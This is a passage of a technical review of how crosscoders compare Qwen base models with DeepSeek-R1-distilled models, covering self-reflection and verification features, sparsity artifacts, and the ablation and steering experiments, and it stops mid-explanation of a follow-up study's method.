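# Crosscoder features for self-reflection and verification in distilled reasoning models

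## Background: distilled reasoning models and the crosscoder comparison

Reasoning distillation improves a small language model's performance on mathematics, programming and similar problems by fine-tuning it to reproduce long worked solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. Scores on reasoning tests usually rise considerably, but it is harder to see what the training changes inside the small model. Baek and Tegmark (2025) investigate these changes in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*.

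David Baek and Max Tegmark, both at MIT, compared models from Alibaba's Qwen series with distilled models, which are versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They used a crosscoder, a small auxiliary network that learns one shared list of internal features for two models. They found features for self-reflection and for checking computations, and some of the reasoning features belonged mainly to the distilled model. They could push a distilled model towards over-thinking or a terser style by intervening on such features. They also saw tentative signs that larger distilled models organise their representations more regularly.

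Baek and Tegmark posted *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* as a preprint on 5 March 2025, revised it on 25 March, and published it through a workshop on trust in language models at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The central claim is worded differently in two versions of the abstract. In the version on the conference's page, the distilled models have reasoning feature directions that are "significantly different" from those of their base models. In the version that accompanies the workshop record, the directions are "unique" to the distilled models. The second claim is much stronger, because it means the directions have no counterpart in the base models.

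### DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it

R1's reflective writing style goes back to a precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained that model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers in the required format without constraining the reasoning that led to them. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew much longer, and their vocabulary changed.

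*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's longer technical account of the same work, reports that the frequency of ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Words like "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively", known as hesitation tokens, often begin a reconsideration in a reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its final answer. Much of the later argument about R1's descendants concerns these tokens.

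R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Guo and colleagues therefore began R1's training with a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning. During this process they built the dataset later used for distillation. They sampled several solutions to each problem from an intermediate version of R1, kept only the correct ones, and filtered out traces with mixed languages or long paragraphs. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which they added about 200,000 covering writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. Of the 804,745 samples in total, 395,285 are mathematics and 211,129 are code. The samples average 5,355 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the whole set contains roughly 4.3 billion tokens.

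Distillation consisted of two or three passes over this data. DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to the smaller models, so they learned only by predicting the next token of text they had not generated. In one mathematics trace that DeepSeek prints, for example, the model that wrote it often uses "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Shortly before the end, it substitutes its answer into the simplified formula it has derived to confirm that the result is a whole number. A model trained on such a trace learns the check and the phrases that announce it from the same tokens, and the training objective does not distinguish between them.

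Baek and Tegmark worked with the Qwen-based models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The paper *DeepSeek-R1* lists the base model for each, along with test results, including scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems.

| Distilled model | Base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% |
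| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% |

The two smaller models started from bases that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, while the 14B model started from a general one. Any trend across the three sizes could therefore reflect the kind of base model as well as its size. This complicates the suggestion that larger distilled models have more orderly representations, because a general model may have had more to learn from mathematical traces, or may have organised what it learned differently from the start.

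Two more things complicate using the base model as a clean baseline. A quarter of the distillation data has little to do with hard reasoning, so the distilled model also learned to behave like a chat assistant, and a feature found only after distillation could come from that. The base models may also have been trained on reasoning traces already. When DeepSeek's researchers wanted a base model that had certainly not been, they used Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The Qwen2.5 base models in the table are newer than Qwen2-Math-7B.

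### Features and sparse autoencoders

All these models are transformers, a type of network that keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token of its input. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it, so the vector carries what the model has computed so far about the token and its context.

An activation vector is a long list of numbers, which researchers would like to rewrite in more meaningful units. They usually assume that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. A feature here is a learned direction that is active on few tokens and ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as text in French or a step that checks a sum.

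A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from data. It takes an activation vector *a* and computes a list of feature activations *f*, then tries to rebuild *a* from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's decoder vector, the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimizes the difference between the reconstruction and the original, plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most features off at any given token. If this works, a few features account for each vector, and a person can learn what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is most active.

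Separate autoencoders trained on the base model and the distilled model are hard to compare because training involves chance, so two runs may divide the same concepts differently. Researchers would have to match tens of thousands of features between them, and an unmatched feature might reflect either a real change in the model or chance in training.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) avoided the matching problem by learning a single list of features. Their group at Anthropic published the method that October in a preliminary research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They designed the method largely to track features across the layers of one model, but the same mathematics applies to two models.

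The procedure starts by running the same text through both models. At each token this gives two vectors, $a^{B}$ from the base model and $a^{D}$ from the distilled model. Each has its own encoder matrix, and the crosscoder adds the two results before applying the ReLU:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{B}\,a^{B} + W_{enc}^{D}\,a^{D} + b_{enc}\right)$$

So there is one activation per feature per token, shared by the two models. Two decoders then reconstruct the two vectors separately from that one list:

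$$\hat{a}^{B} = W_{dec}^{B}\,f + b_{dec}^{B}, \qquad \hat{a}^{D} = W_{dec}^{D}\,f + b_{dec}^{D}$$

Every feature *i* thus has two decoder vectors, $d_i^{B}$ and $d_i^{D}$. They may point in different directions and have different lengths. Training minimises the loss

$$\|a^{B}-\hat{a}^{B}\|^2 + \|a^{D}-\hat{a}^{D}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^{B}\| + \|d_i^{D}\|\right)$$

where the first two terms measure reconstruction error and the third is the sparsity penalty, with λ setting its strength. The penalty multiplies each activation by the lengths of the decoder vectors because the crosscoder could otherwise cheat: it could make every activation tiny and every decoder vector long, and pay almost nothing for the same reconstruction.

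Lindsey and colleagues prefer to add the lengths of the two decoder vectors when the aim is to find features specific to one model, though they note that it might seem natural to treat the two as one long vector and use its length. The sum penalizes a small second vector more heavily. If a feature has a distilled decoder vector of length 1, adding a base decoder vector of length 0.1 raises the penalty from 1 to 1.1 under the sum, but only to about 1.005 under the alternative. With the sum, the crosscoder therefore tends to drop the weaker vector altogether, which helps to separate the features into groups. However, it can also drop a base decoder vector that the base model had some use for.

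A feature's shared activation does not show which model it came from. When a feature fires on the word "Wait" in a trace, the distilled model's vector may account for the entire activation, with the base model's vector contributing nothing. A feature's firing on some text is therefore no evidence that the base model represents the feature. Evidence about each model has to come from the decoder vectors, the only part of the result that shows how much the feature contributes to each model's reconstruction.

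Anthropic's first test compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, using a million features. The ratio of decoder lengths split the features into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model, and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own. Lindsey and colleagues reported some readable examples but said that they had picked them by hand and could not immediately make sense of most of the model-specific features. They also suspected that the method is better suited to cases where fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total computation. Two or three passes over 800,000 samples take little computation compared with pretraining a modern language model, so the crosscoder may not work best on distilled models.

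### Scoring which model a feature belongs to

The relative decoder norm of a feature is the length of its distilled decoder vector divided by the length of its base decoder vector. A ratio like this is awkward to plot, since it runs to infinity as the base vector shrinks to zero. Baek and Tegmark used a normalized relative norm (NRN), which squeezes the same information into the range from 0 to 1:

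$$\mathrm{NRN}_i = \frac{\|d_i^{D}\|}{\|d_i^{D}\| + \|d_i^{B}\|}$$

If a feature's decoder vectors have lengths of 0.9 in the distilled model and 0.3 in the base model, the ratio is 3 and the NRN is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. If the two lengths were swapped, the NRN would be 0.25. A feature whose decoder vectors have equal lengths in both models has an NRN of 0.5, and one with an NRN close to 1 is a distilled-only feature.

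Published scores are not always interchangeable, because papers calculate them differently. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a later variant of the method, puts the base model's norm in the numerator, so the feature in the example would score 0.25. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the two norms by the larger norm and rescale, which gives the same feature 0.83. They label a feature as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if it scores at least 0.9, which requires its norm in that model to be at least five times its norm in the base model. An NRN of 0.9 requires a ninefold difference.

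The NRN also ignores the direction of the decoder vectors, so a feature at 0.5 may still have changed. In the Claude comparison, the two decoder vectors of a shared feature almost always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand features the agreement was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. The score is also sensitive to the scale of activations, which Minder and colleagues noticed were larger in their chat model than in its base, moving the whole distribution towards the chat side. They showed that the sparsity penalty alone can push a base decoder norm close to zero, so a norm near zero does not prove that the base model lacks the concept.

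### The data and the training run

Baek and Tegmark trained their crosscoder, which has 32,768 features, on the residual stream halfway through the models' layers. Researchers often choose the middle layer because they expect the richest representations there. However, the comparison could miss features that form only in later layers, close to where the model chooses the next word.

The training text consisted of 200 million tokens from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of reasoning traces that R1 wrote on problems in mathematics, science and code, and 200 million tokens from RedPajama, a corpus of general text. Because the traces made up half the data, the dictionary was bound to have many reasoning features, whereas a dictionary of the same size trained without them might have had very few. The number of reasoning features therefore reflects the choice of text as well as the models.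 On the traces, both models were also processing R1's words, including the hesitation tokens, whether or not they would have produced those words themselves.

Other researchers have since adopted this method. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) follows Baek and Tegmark in training a crosscoder on the middle layer with 200 million tokens from each of the same two datasets. It merges and shuffles the datasets so that the crosscoder never trains on one kind of text alone. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) applies a crosscoder with the same type of sparsity penalty to another of DeepSeek's distilled models, the 8-billion-parameter one built on Meta's Llama, and focuses on the moments just before the model writes "wait".

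## What the learned features show

### Most features belong to both models

Baek and Tegmark found that most of the 32,768 features are shared, with an NRN near 0.5. Their plot for the 14B pair has a single peak there, and the number of features falls roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1. Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model produced three distinct groups, which gave an obvious cutoff for the features of the fine-tuned model. The Qwen features thin out gradually, so the number that count as distilled-only depends on the cutoff chosen.

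*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* reports the same pattern in two other Qwen models. Its experiment is better controlled because the researchers trained each base model on the same data in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed the features more slowly and kept them closer to the base model's. Reasoning distillation is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so this result supports the idea that distillation changes the features in the crosscoder's dictionary. However, both studies trained their crosscoders with the same kind of loss, so they share any distortion it introduces.

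### The features at the two ends

Baek and Tegmark sorted the features by NRN and had GPT-4o-mini label the 100 highest and the 100 lowest, each group about 0.3% of the dictionary. The top group included features for self-reflection, where a model notices that its reasoning may be wrong and corrects itself, and for verifying results.

The paper illustrates both with passages that activate features of the 1.5B crosscoder. In one self-reflection passage, the writer looks for the orthocenter of a triangle, the point where its three altitudes meet. The writer calculates the slope of one altitude, finds where it crosses the line x = 5, places the orthocenter at (5, 15/4), then starts a new sentence with "Wait". In the other passage, which is about a number pattern, the writer tests a formula on the smallest case, wonders whether the problem's examples start from a larger one, sees that the constraints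 allow the smallest case anyway, and breaks off at "But let".

In one verification passage, the writer works through a test case for a programming problem. Given the binary string 00110011, the writer finds the first and last 1, extracts the stretch between them, sees that it contains zeros, and concludes that the output should be NO. In the other passage, the writer again expands an algebraic expression and collects the x² terms.

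These passages fit their labels, but they would also fit simpler ones. Both self-reflection passages end just after a word that often opens a reconsideration, so a feature that responded only to "Wait" and "But" at the start of a sentence could also have picked them out. The algebra passage contains "Wait" too. The binary string passage is the best evidence for a verification feature, because the writer checks something there without using a hesitation word. A score for how well each label predicts where its feature fires in new text would help, but Baek and Tegmark report none. Minder and colleagues scored their labels this way, using non-activating passages with similar content as the comparison.

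Baek and Tegmark also searched the dictionary for features that fire often on "Wait" (self-reflection), "Therefore" and "Thus" (deduction), "Alternatively" (alternative reasoning), or "But" and "However" (contrast). They found some in these categories that belonged almost entirely to one model. Searching by word finds candidates quickly, but it ties each type of reasoning to a few words in advance. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* criticises the approach for that reason and instead selects features by whether they distinguish problems that only the trained model solves.

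### Reasoning features in the base model

Some of the 100 lowest-scoring features, which belong mainly to the base model, also fire in reasoning contexts. This could count against the view that distillation introduced self-reflection. Baek and Tegmark believe that these features only detect the word "wait", because manipulating them did not make the base model correct itself more, and removing reasoning features had little effect on its predictions. The base model also rarely corrects itself and gives words like "wait" much lower logits, so they think it is unlikely to have developed a self-reflection feature.

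The first two reasons rest on interventions, which the next section examines. The third is weaker than it looks because it treats what the base model tends to write as evidence of what it can represent. A model may represent that a passage expresses doubt without tending to write such passages. During the crosscoder's training, the base model processed R1's traces, and detecting that the reasoning has just changed direction helps to predict the next words of a trace.

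The word-detector explanation could also apply to the distilled model. Like a base-side feature that fires on "Wait", a distilled-only feature that does so may be only a token feature. Distinguishing the two features would require a test beyond examining their activating texts.

### Whether a high NRN means a new feature

A feature can have a high NRN even if distillation did not create it. Minder and colleagues, whose paper appeared a few weeks after Baek and Tegmark's, found two ways this can happen. Both result from the L1 penalty, the sparsity term that weights each activation by the lengths of its decoder vectors.

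They call one of them Complete Shrinkage. If the base model uses a feature only weakly, the penalty can remove its decoder vector entirely. Suppose that a feature's activation is fixed at 1 and that the penalty strength λ is 0.5. For a model that truly uses the feature with strength *s*, training chooses the decoder length *d* that minimises

$$(s-d)^2 + 0.5\,d$$

The best decoder length is *d* = *s* − 0.25, or zero if *s* is smaller than 0.25. If the distilled model uses the feature with strength 1 and the base model uses it with strength 0.2, the decoder lengths are 0.75 and 0, which gives an NRN of 1. The true strengths would give 1 / 1.2, or about 0.83. Distillation made this feature five times stronger, but the score suggests that the base model never had it.

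Latent Decoupling arises when the crosscoder splits a concept that both models have into a base-only feature and a distilled-only feature. One shared feature with activation α and two decoder vectors of length 1 adds α(1 + 1) = 2α to the L1 penalty. Two exclusive features, each with activation α and one decoder vector of length 1, also add 2α in total and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. If the two models also use the concept in slightly different places, two exclusive features can cover every use, whereas a full description with a shared feature would take three, the shared one plus one for each model's extra uses.

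This could account for the reasoning features at both ends of the Qwen dictionary. For example, both models might represent a change of course at the word "Wait", while the distilled model also represents it a few words earlier, when a correction is becoming likely. An L1 crosscoder could describe this with a base-only feature for "Wait" and a distilled-only feature for "Wait" and the words before it. The base-only feature would look like a leftover token detector and the distilled-only feature like a new self-reflection feature, even though the two models would share most of the concept. In their own L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a feature found only in one model pointed in nearly the same direction as a feature found only in the other. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference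 in how the models use a concept.

### Checking for the artifacts

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature that seems exclusive to the fine-tuned model and asks how much of the base model's activations the feature could explain after all. For feature *j*, with activation $f_j$ and fine-tuned decoder vector $d_j$, they find the multiplier β that minimises

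$$\sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j - y_i\right\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is a target vector at token *i*. They fit β once for the base model and once for the fine-tuned model, then divide the first by the second. When the target is what the other features fail to reconstruct, a high ratio indicates Complete Shrinkage, because the base activations contain a contribution that the crosscoder dropped. When the target is the reconstruction itself, a high ratio indicates Latent Decoupling, because other features are already supplying the same direction to the base model. A feature that truly belongs to the fine-tuned model should score low on both.

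The check covered Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. Of the L1 crosscoder's 73,728 features, 3,176 were classed as chat-only, and most of these failed the check. To pass, a feature needed a ratio below 0.2 for shrinkage and below 0.5 for decoupling.

To address this, they trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which does not penalise decoder length. BatchTopK keeps only the features with the largest activations, weighted by decoder length, so that a fixed average number are active per token. A shared feature counts once towards that number, while a concept split into two features counts twice, so training discourages splitting.

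| Feature group | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the check. This count doesn't show how many of the original 3,176 were real, because the two dictionaries were trained separately and the BatchTopK one also has genuine chat features below the cutoff. When Minder and colleagues compared equal numbers of top-ranked features from each, more of the BatchTopK features passed at every threshold they set. The L1 crosscoders they trained on two Llama models had the same problem.

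The norm-based score was also a poor guide to how features affected behaviour in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues added selected chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest chat-specificity scores closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few words of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. With L1, the lower-scoring half did slightly better over those words.

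Baek and Tegmark used a loss prone to these artifacts, and they don't report checking for them with Latent Scaling or any other method. The share of their distilled-only features that would pass such a check is therefore unknown. It can't be inferred from the Gemma figures, because chat training and reasoning distillation may change a model in different ways. Later papers account for these artifacts. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* sorts features from an L1 crosscoder into base, shared and fine-tuned, but advises readers to take the sorting "with a grain of salt", and *Delta-Crosscoder* uses BatchTopK to avoid the problem.

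### Why exclusive features are hard to find and read

Even features exclusive to one model can be difficult to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary 2025 note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so an exclusive feature has to be useful in more places to get a slot. In simulations, exclusive features became overactive with 700 true concepts and 1,024 dictionary slots, but not with 450 concepts and 4,096 slots.

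The researchers reduced the competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and penalising those less. Most exclusive features then had a recognisable meaning. But the two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and those with a clear meaning fired in similar contexts in both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could not fully explain this symmetry. They suggest that fine-tuning may slightly change when an existing feature fires, so the crosscoder learns both an old and a new version. The reasoning features at both ends of the Qwen dictionary could have the same origin.

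In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, a feature in one model's part cannot contribute to the other model's reconstruction. In simulations, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but it usually also raised more false alarms. On real models, most features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, so they recommend the method as a first screen. It also worked poorly in early trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions, which is the comparison that matters for distillation. Jiralerspong and Bricken add that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other may still represent the same concept in a different form.

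A model can also improve at reasoning without gaining any exclusive features. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK crosscoders with the same size and the same mixture of reasoning traces and general text as Baek and Tegmark's. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on solutions from a larger model. Its average score on three mathematics competitions rose from 9.7% to 18.9%, but every feature kept an NRN close to 0.5. Training changed how often existing features fired. Features for "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But" fired less, and one for laying out a plan step by step fired more.

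This does not show that DeepSeek's distillation worked the same way. Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own setup, which used 704 solutions, while DeepSeek's dataset had about 800,000 samples. BatchTopK also favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. A more direct test would be to train a BatchTopK crosscoder on Baek and Tegmark's own model pairs, or to apply Latent Scaling to their existing features.

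### Whether larger distilled models have more features of their own

Baek and Tegmark found a higher average NRN for the 14B pair than for the smaller pairs, and suggest that larger distilled models may have more unique features. They base this on three averages, one for each pair of models.

A mean NRN of 0.52 doesn't determine how many features are distilled-only. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, it could arise because about 1,300 have an NRN of 1 and the rest 0.5, or because every feature has an NRN of 0.52, in which case none is distilled-only. The second case requires only that the distilled decoder vectors be about 8% longer than the base ones. A general difference in the size of the two models' activations could produce that, and Minder and colleagues saw such a shift in Gemma. The paper mentions no normalisation of activations, whereas Yu and colleagues rescaled each model's activations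 to the same total variance before training.

The three pairs also differ in the type of base model, since only the 14B model started from a general rather than a mathematical base. All three crosscoders had the same number of features, so competition for them was probably strongest in the largest model, which could affect how the crosscoder divides features between the two models. Counting the features above a fixed NRN, after normalising the activations and checking for artifacts, would address the measurement problems. Separating the effect of size from that of the base model type would require more pairs.

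### The parallelogram test

Baek and Tegmark also asked whether distillation makes a model's representations more orderly. Their test uses pairs of items that stand in the same relation, such as two countries and their capitals. If a model represents the relation consistently, the step from France to Paris should match the step from Japan to Tokyo, and the four points should form a parallelogram. For points *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, where *a* relates to *b* as *c* relates to *d*, the parallelogram loss is

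$$\frac{\|a-b-c+d\|}{\sqrt{\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2+\|c\|^2+\|d\|^2}}$$

The points (1,0), (1,1), (3,0) and (3,1) form a parallelogram, so the numerator and the loss are 0. Moving the last point to (3,2) makes the numerator 1. The squared lengths are then 1, 2, 9 and 13, which add up to 25, so the loss is 1/√25, or 0.2. Four vectors at right angles to one another would have a loss of 1, whatever their lengths.

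Baek and Tegmark reduced the activations to a few principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and compared the losses of the base and distilled models across several classes of relation. The base model had the more regular geometry at 1.5B parameters, but the distilled model did better on every class at 14B. They conclude that larger distilled models may develop more structured representations, and that this structure correlates with better distillation performance.

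The correlation is real, but model size could explain it. The larger distilled models also score higher on AIME and MATH-500, so anything else that increases with size will also correlate with successful distillation. The base model also changes at 14B, which complicates the comparison. To show that orderly geometry helps a model learn from reasoning traces, researchers would have to vary the geometry while holding size and training data fixed, then measure the effect on reasoning. The test also doesn't directly measure self-reflection or verification, since a model could store relations between items very neatly and still never check its work.

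## What happens when the features are removed or amplified

The passages that activate a feature show when it fires, but not whether it affects what the model writes next. To test that, researchers have to intervene while the model runs. In ablation, they set the feature's activation to zero and measure what changes. In steering, they add the feature's decoder vector to the model's activations. Baek and Tegmark tried both on the Qwen models.

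### Removing reasoning features

Their ablation covered the four kinds of reasoning from their word search and used the same target words, such as "Wait" for self-reflection. For each kind, they took the features that fire on its target words, kept those with an NRN above 0.5, and zeroed the ones that fire most often, using six cutoffs from the top 0.5% to the top 20%. They measured the average change in the target word's logit over 100 randomly chosen target tokens. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate next token before it turns the scores into probabilities.

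The distilled model's logit dropped in all four categories, while the base model's stayed almost the same. Baek and Tegmark plot these changes but give no values in the text. They conclude that the features cause certain types of reasoning in the distilled model and have relatively little effect in the base model.

That conclusion goes further than the measurement, which shows only how strongly a model favours a particular word. A model that is less inclined to write "Wait" may still correct itself in other words. Baek and Tegmark report no test in which a model solved problems with the features removed, so we don't know whether the model would have made more mistakes or caught fewer of them.

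Verification is not one of the four categories. It is hard to fit into an experiment built on target words because it has no typical opening word. Baek and Tegmark never tested the verification feature by intervention, so the only evidence for it is its label and the passages that activate it.

### Why the base model barely reacted

The contrast between the two models looks like evidence that distillation gave these features their role. But the way Baek and Tegmark chose the features would produce some contrast anyway. An NRN above 0.5 means that the feature's decoder vector is shorter in the base model than in the distilled one. Both models share the feature's activation, so zeroing it removes a vector of length

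$$f_i\,\|d_i^{B}\| \quad\text{from the base model and}\quad f_i\,\|d_i^{D}\| \quad\text{from the distilled model.}$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, and its decoder vectors have length 0.9 in the distilled model and 0.3 in the base model. Ablating it removes a vector of length 3.6 from the distilled model and one of length 1.2 from the base model. Because the change to the distilled model is three times as large, its logits would probably shift more even if both models used the feature in the same way. If a feature has an NRN of 1, ablation removes nothing from the base model, so that model's logits cannot change.

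How much this matters depends on how far above 0.5 the ablated features' NRNs are, which Baek and Tegmark do not report. If most are close to 1, the base model's stability follows largely from the selection. If most are just above 0.5, the selection makes little difference, since at 0.51 the distilled vector is only 4% longer. The contrast would then be a real finding about features that both models have. It would suggest that the distilled model's later layers had learned to turn an existing signal into the word "Wait", not that distillation had created the signal.

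A fairer comparison would remove vectors of equal length from both models. Researchers could also run the reverse experiment, ablating features with an NRN below 0.5 to see whether this affects the base model more. Choosing features by something other than decoder length would help too. In their own L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found that Latent Scaling identified the features with the most influence on the chat model's predictions, which the norm-based score had failed to do.

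The reverse experiment would also fill a gap in Baek and Tegmark's argument that the base-side features merely detect the word "wait". The argument relies partly on the ablation, but the ablation only covered features with an NRN above 0.5, so it did not test the base-side features, whose NRN is near 0.

The paper's failed attempt to steer the base model towards self-correction is more direct evidence, though the paper doesn't list the features, steering strengths or prompts used. The attempt may have failed because the feature has no role in self-correction, or because the steering strength was wrong.

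### Whether the drop is specific to the chosen features

The drop in the distilled model is harder to dismiss because the features clearly contributed to its activations, but it is less certain that they contributed anything specific to "Wait". Only differences between logits affect a model's choice of words. If "Wait" has a logit of 3 and "So" has a logit of 2, "Wait" is about 2.7 times as likely, and it remains so if ablation lowers both logits by 2. Zeroing many frequently active features at once could lower the logits of many words together. Baek and Tegmark don't report how the logits of other words changed or what happens when an equal number of random features is removed.

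The features were selected because they fire on the target word, but a model chooses "Wait" at the preceding token, and the paper does not specify at which tokens the features were zeroed. A feature that fires only once "Wait" has been generated can influence the text that follows but cannot have caused the model to choose that word.

A later experiment shows how much a random control can change the interpretation of a result. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned small models (the students), of up to about a billion parameters, on solutions from reasoning models (the teachers), two of which were DeepSeek's own distilled models. What each student learned was stored in an adapter, a compact set of weight changes added to the frozen original. The researchers then removed a group of directions that the adapters shared and counted how many reflective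 words, such as "wait" and "recheck", the students still wrote. As a control, they removed random directions from the same weight changes, matched for size. The table gives the share of reflective words that remained, averaged over three students for each teacher.

| Directions removed | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as teacher | Qwen3-4B-Thinking as teacher | R1-Distill-Llama-8B as teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
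| Shared group | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Random, from the same weight changes | 29% | 4% | 24% |
| Strongest directions outside the group | 68% | 51% | 118% |

Removing the shared group eliminated at least 95% of the reflective words for every teacher. This is not strong evidence that the group carries the behaviour, because removing random directions also eliminated most of the words. Random removal was almost as effective as removing the shared group with the Qwen3 teacher, and it eliminated about three quarters of the words with the two DeepSeek teachers. Random removal worked this well partly because the random directions overlapped with the shared group.

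Kim and colleagues edited weights, whereas Baek and Tegmark zeroed feature activations, so the percentages from one study don't apply to the other. Still, many different interventions may easily suppress reflective words in a distilled model, so without a control, a large drop in those words is weak evidence about which features matter.

### Steering a distilled model towards longer or shorter answers

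Baek and Tegmark steered a distilled model by adding the decoder vector of a single feature. The two versions of their paper use different examples.

In the first version, Baek and Tegmark asked for the next number in the sequence 1, 2, 3. The unsteered model wrote 289 words and answered 6 because the three numbers add up to 6. With a self-reflection feature added, the model wrote 970 words. It invented five multiple-choice options, repeatedly considered whether people make a mistake by choosing 4, mentioned programming websites, and eventually chose option A, which was 4. They call this "over-thinking" and note that the model checked its answer several times before stopping. The steered model's answer is better, but its reasoning is barely coherent.

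A deductive feature had the opposite effect on the solution to a system of three equations, cutting it from 842 words to 461. Both solutions treat x, y and z as the roots of a cubic polynomial, find by trial that 1 is a root, and arrive at 1, 2 and 3. The steered solution omits remarks like "Hmm, that seems pretty straightforward" and "Great!". Baek and Tegmark suggest that the feature makes the model more confident, since it fires around concluding statements.

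In the revised version, the model computes 5 − 1. Before steering, it subtracts to get 4 and confirms the result by adding 4 and 1 to get 5, without any hesitation words. After steering, it uses imagined coins, a number line, fingers and apples, and repeatedly writes "Wait". On the number line it counts down too far, reaches 1, writes that this "seems right", and later returns to 4 without resolving the contradiction. If the feature represented useful self-reflection, amplifying it should have made errors easier to catch, but in this example it added hesitation words and made the checking worse.

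In the revision's other example, a question about the numbers 16, 32 and 48, the model reaches its answer quickly. The revision also claims less about what causes these effects. The first version labels each output with the feature behind it, such as "steered via self-reflection feature", whereas the revision labels the 5 − 1 example only "before steering" and "after steering". Neither version gives the steering strength, the number of prompts or the accuracy of the steered answers, so readers can't tell how typical the examples are.

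Disrupting a model can also make its text longer and more hesitant. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), Cheng, Lu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and suppressed its most active features while the model was reasoning. Suppressing one of the three features they tested made the text longer and more repetitive, with more phrases in which the model comments on its own thinking. Suppressing another reduced the number of those phrases, and all three interventions damaged the formatting of formulas and final answers. Cheng and colleagues interpret the extra length as compensation for the disturbance. Baek and Tegmark got a similar result by adding a feature, so their 970-word answer could come from amplified self-reflection or from disruption.

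### Finding the features that lead to "wait"

The closest follow-up, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, addresses several of these problems. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues trained crosscoders on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model at three depths. They steered with the crosscoder at layer 15, about halfway through the model, which has 32,768 features, the same number as Baek and Tegmark's.

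From existing reasoning traces, they cut 350 passages that stop immediately before a "wait". They then asked how much each feature contributed to the probability *M* that the next token would be some spelling of the word. The exact contribution is the fall in *M* when the feature's activation is set to zero. Measuring it separately for every feature would take more than 32,000 runs of the model per passage, so they used a linear approximation:

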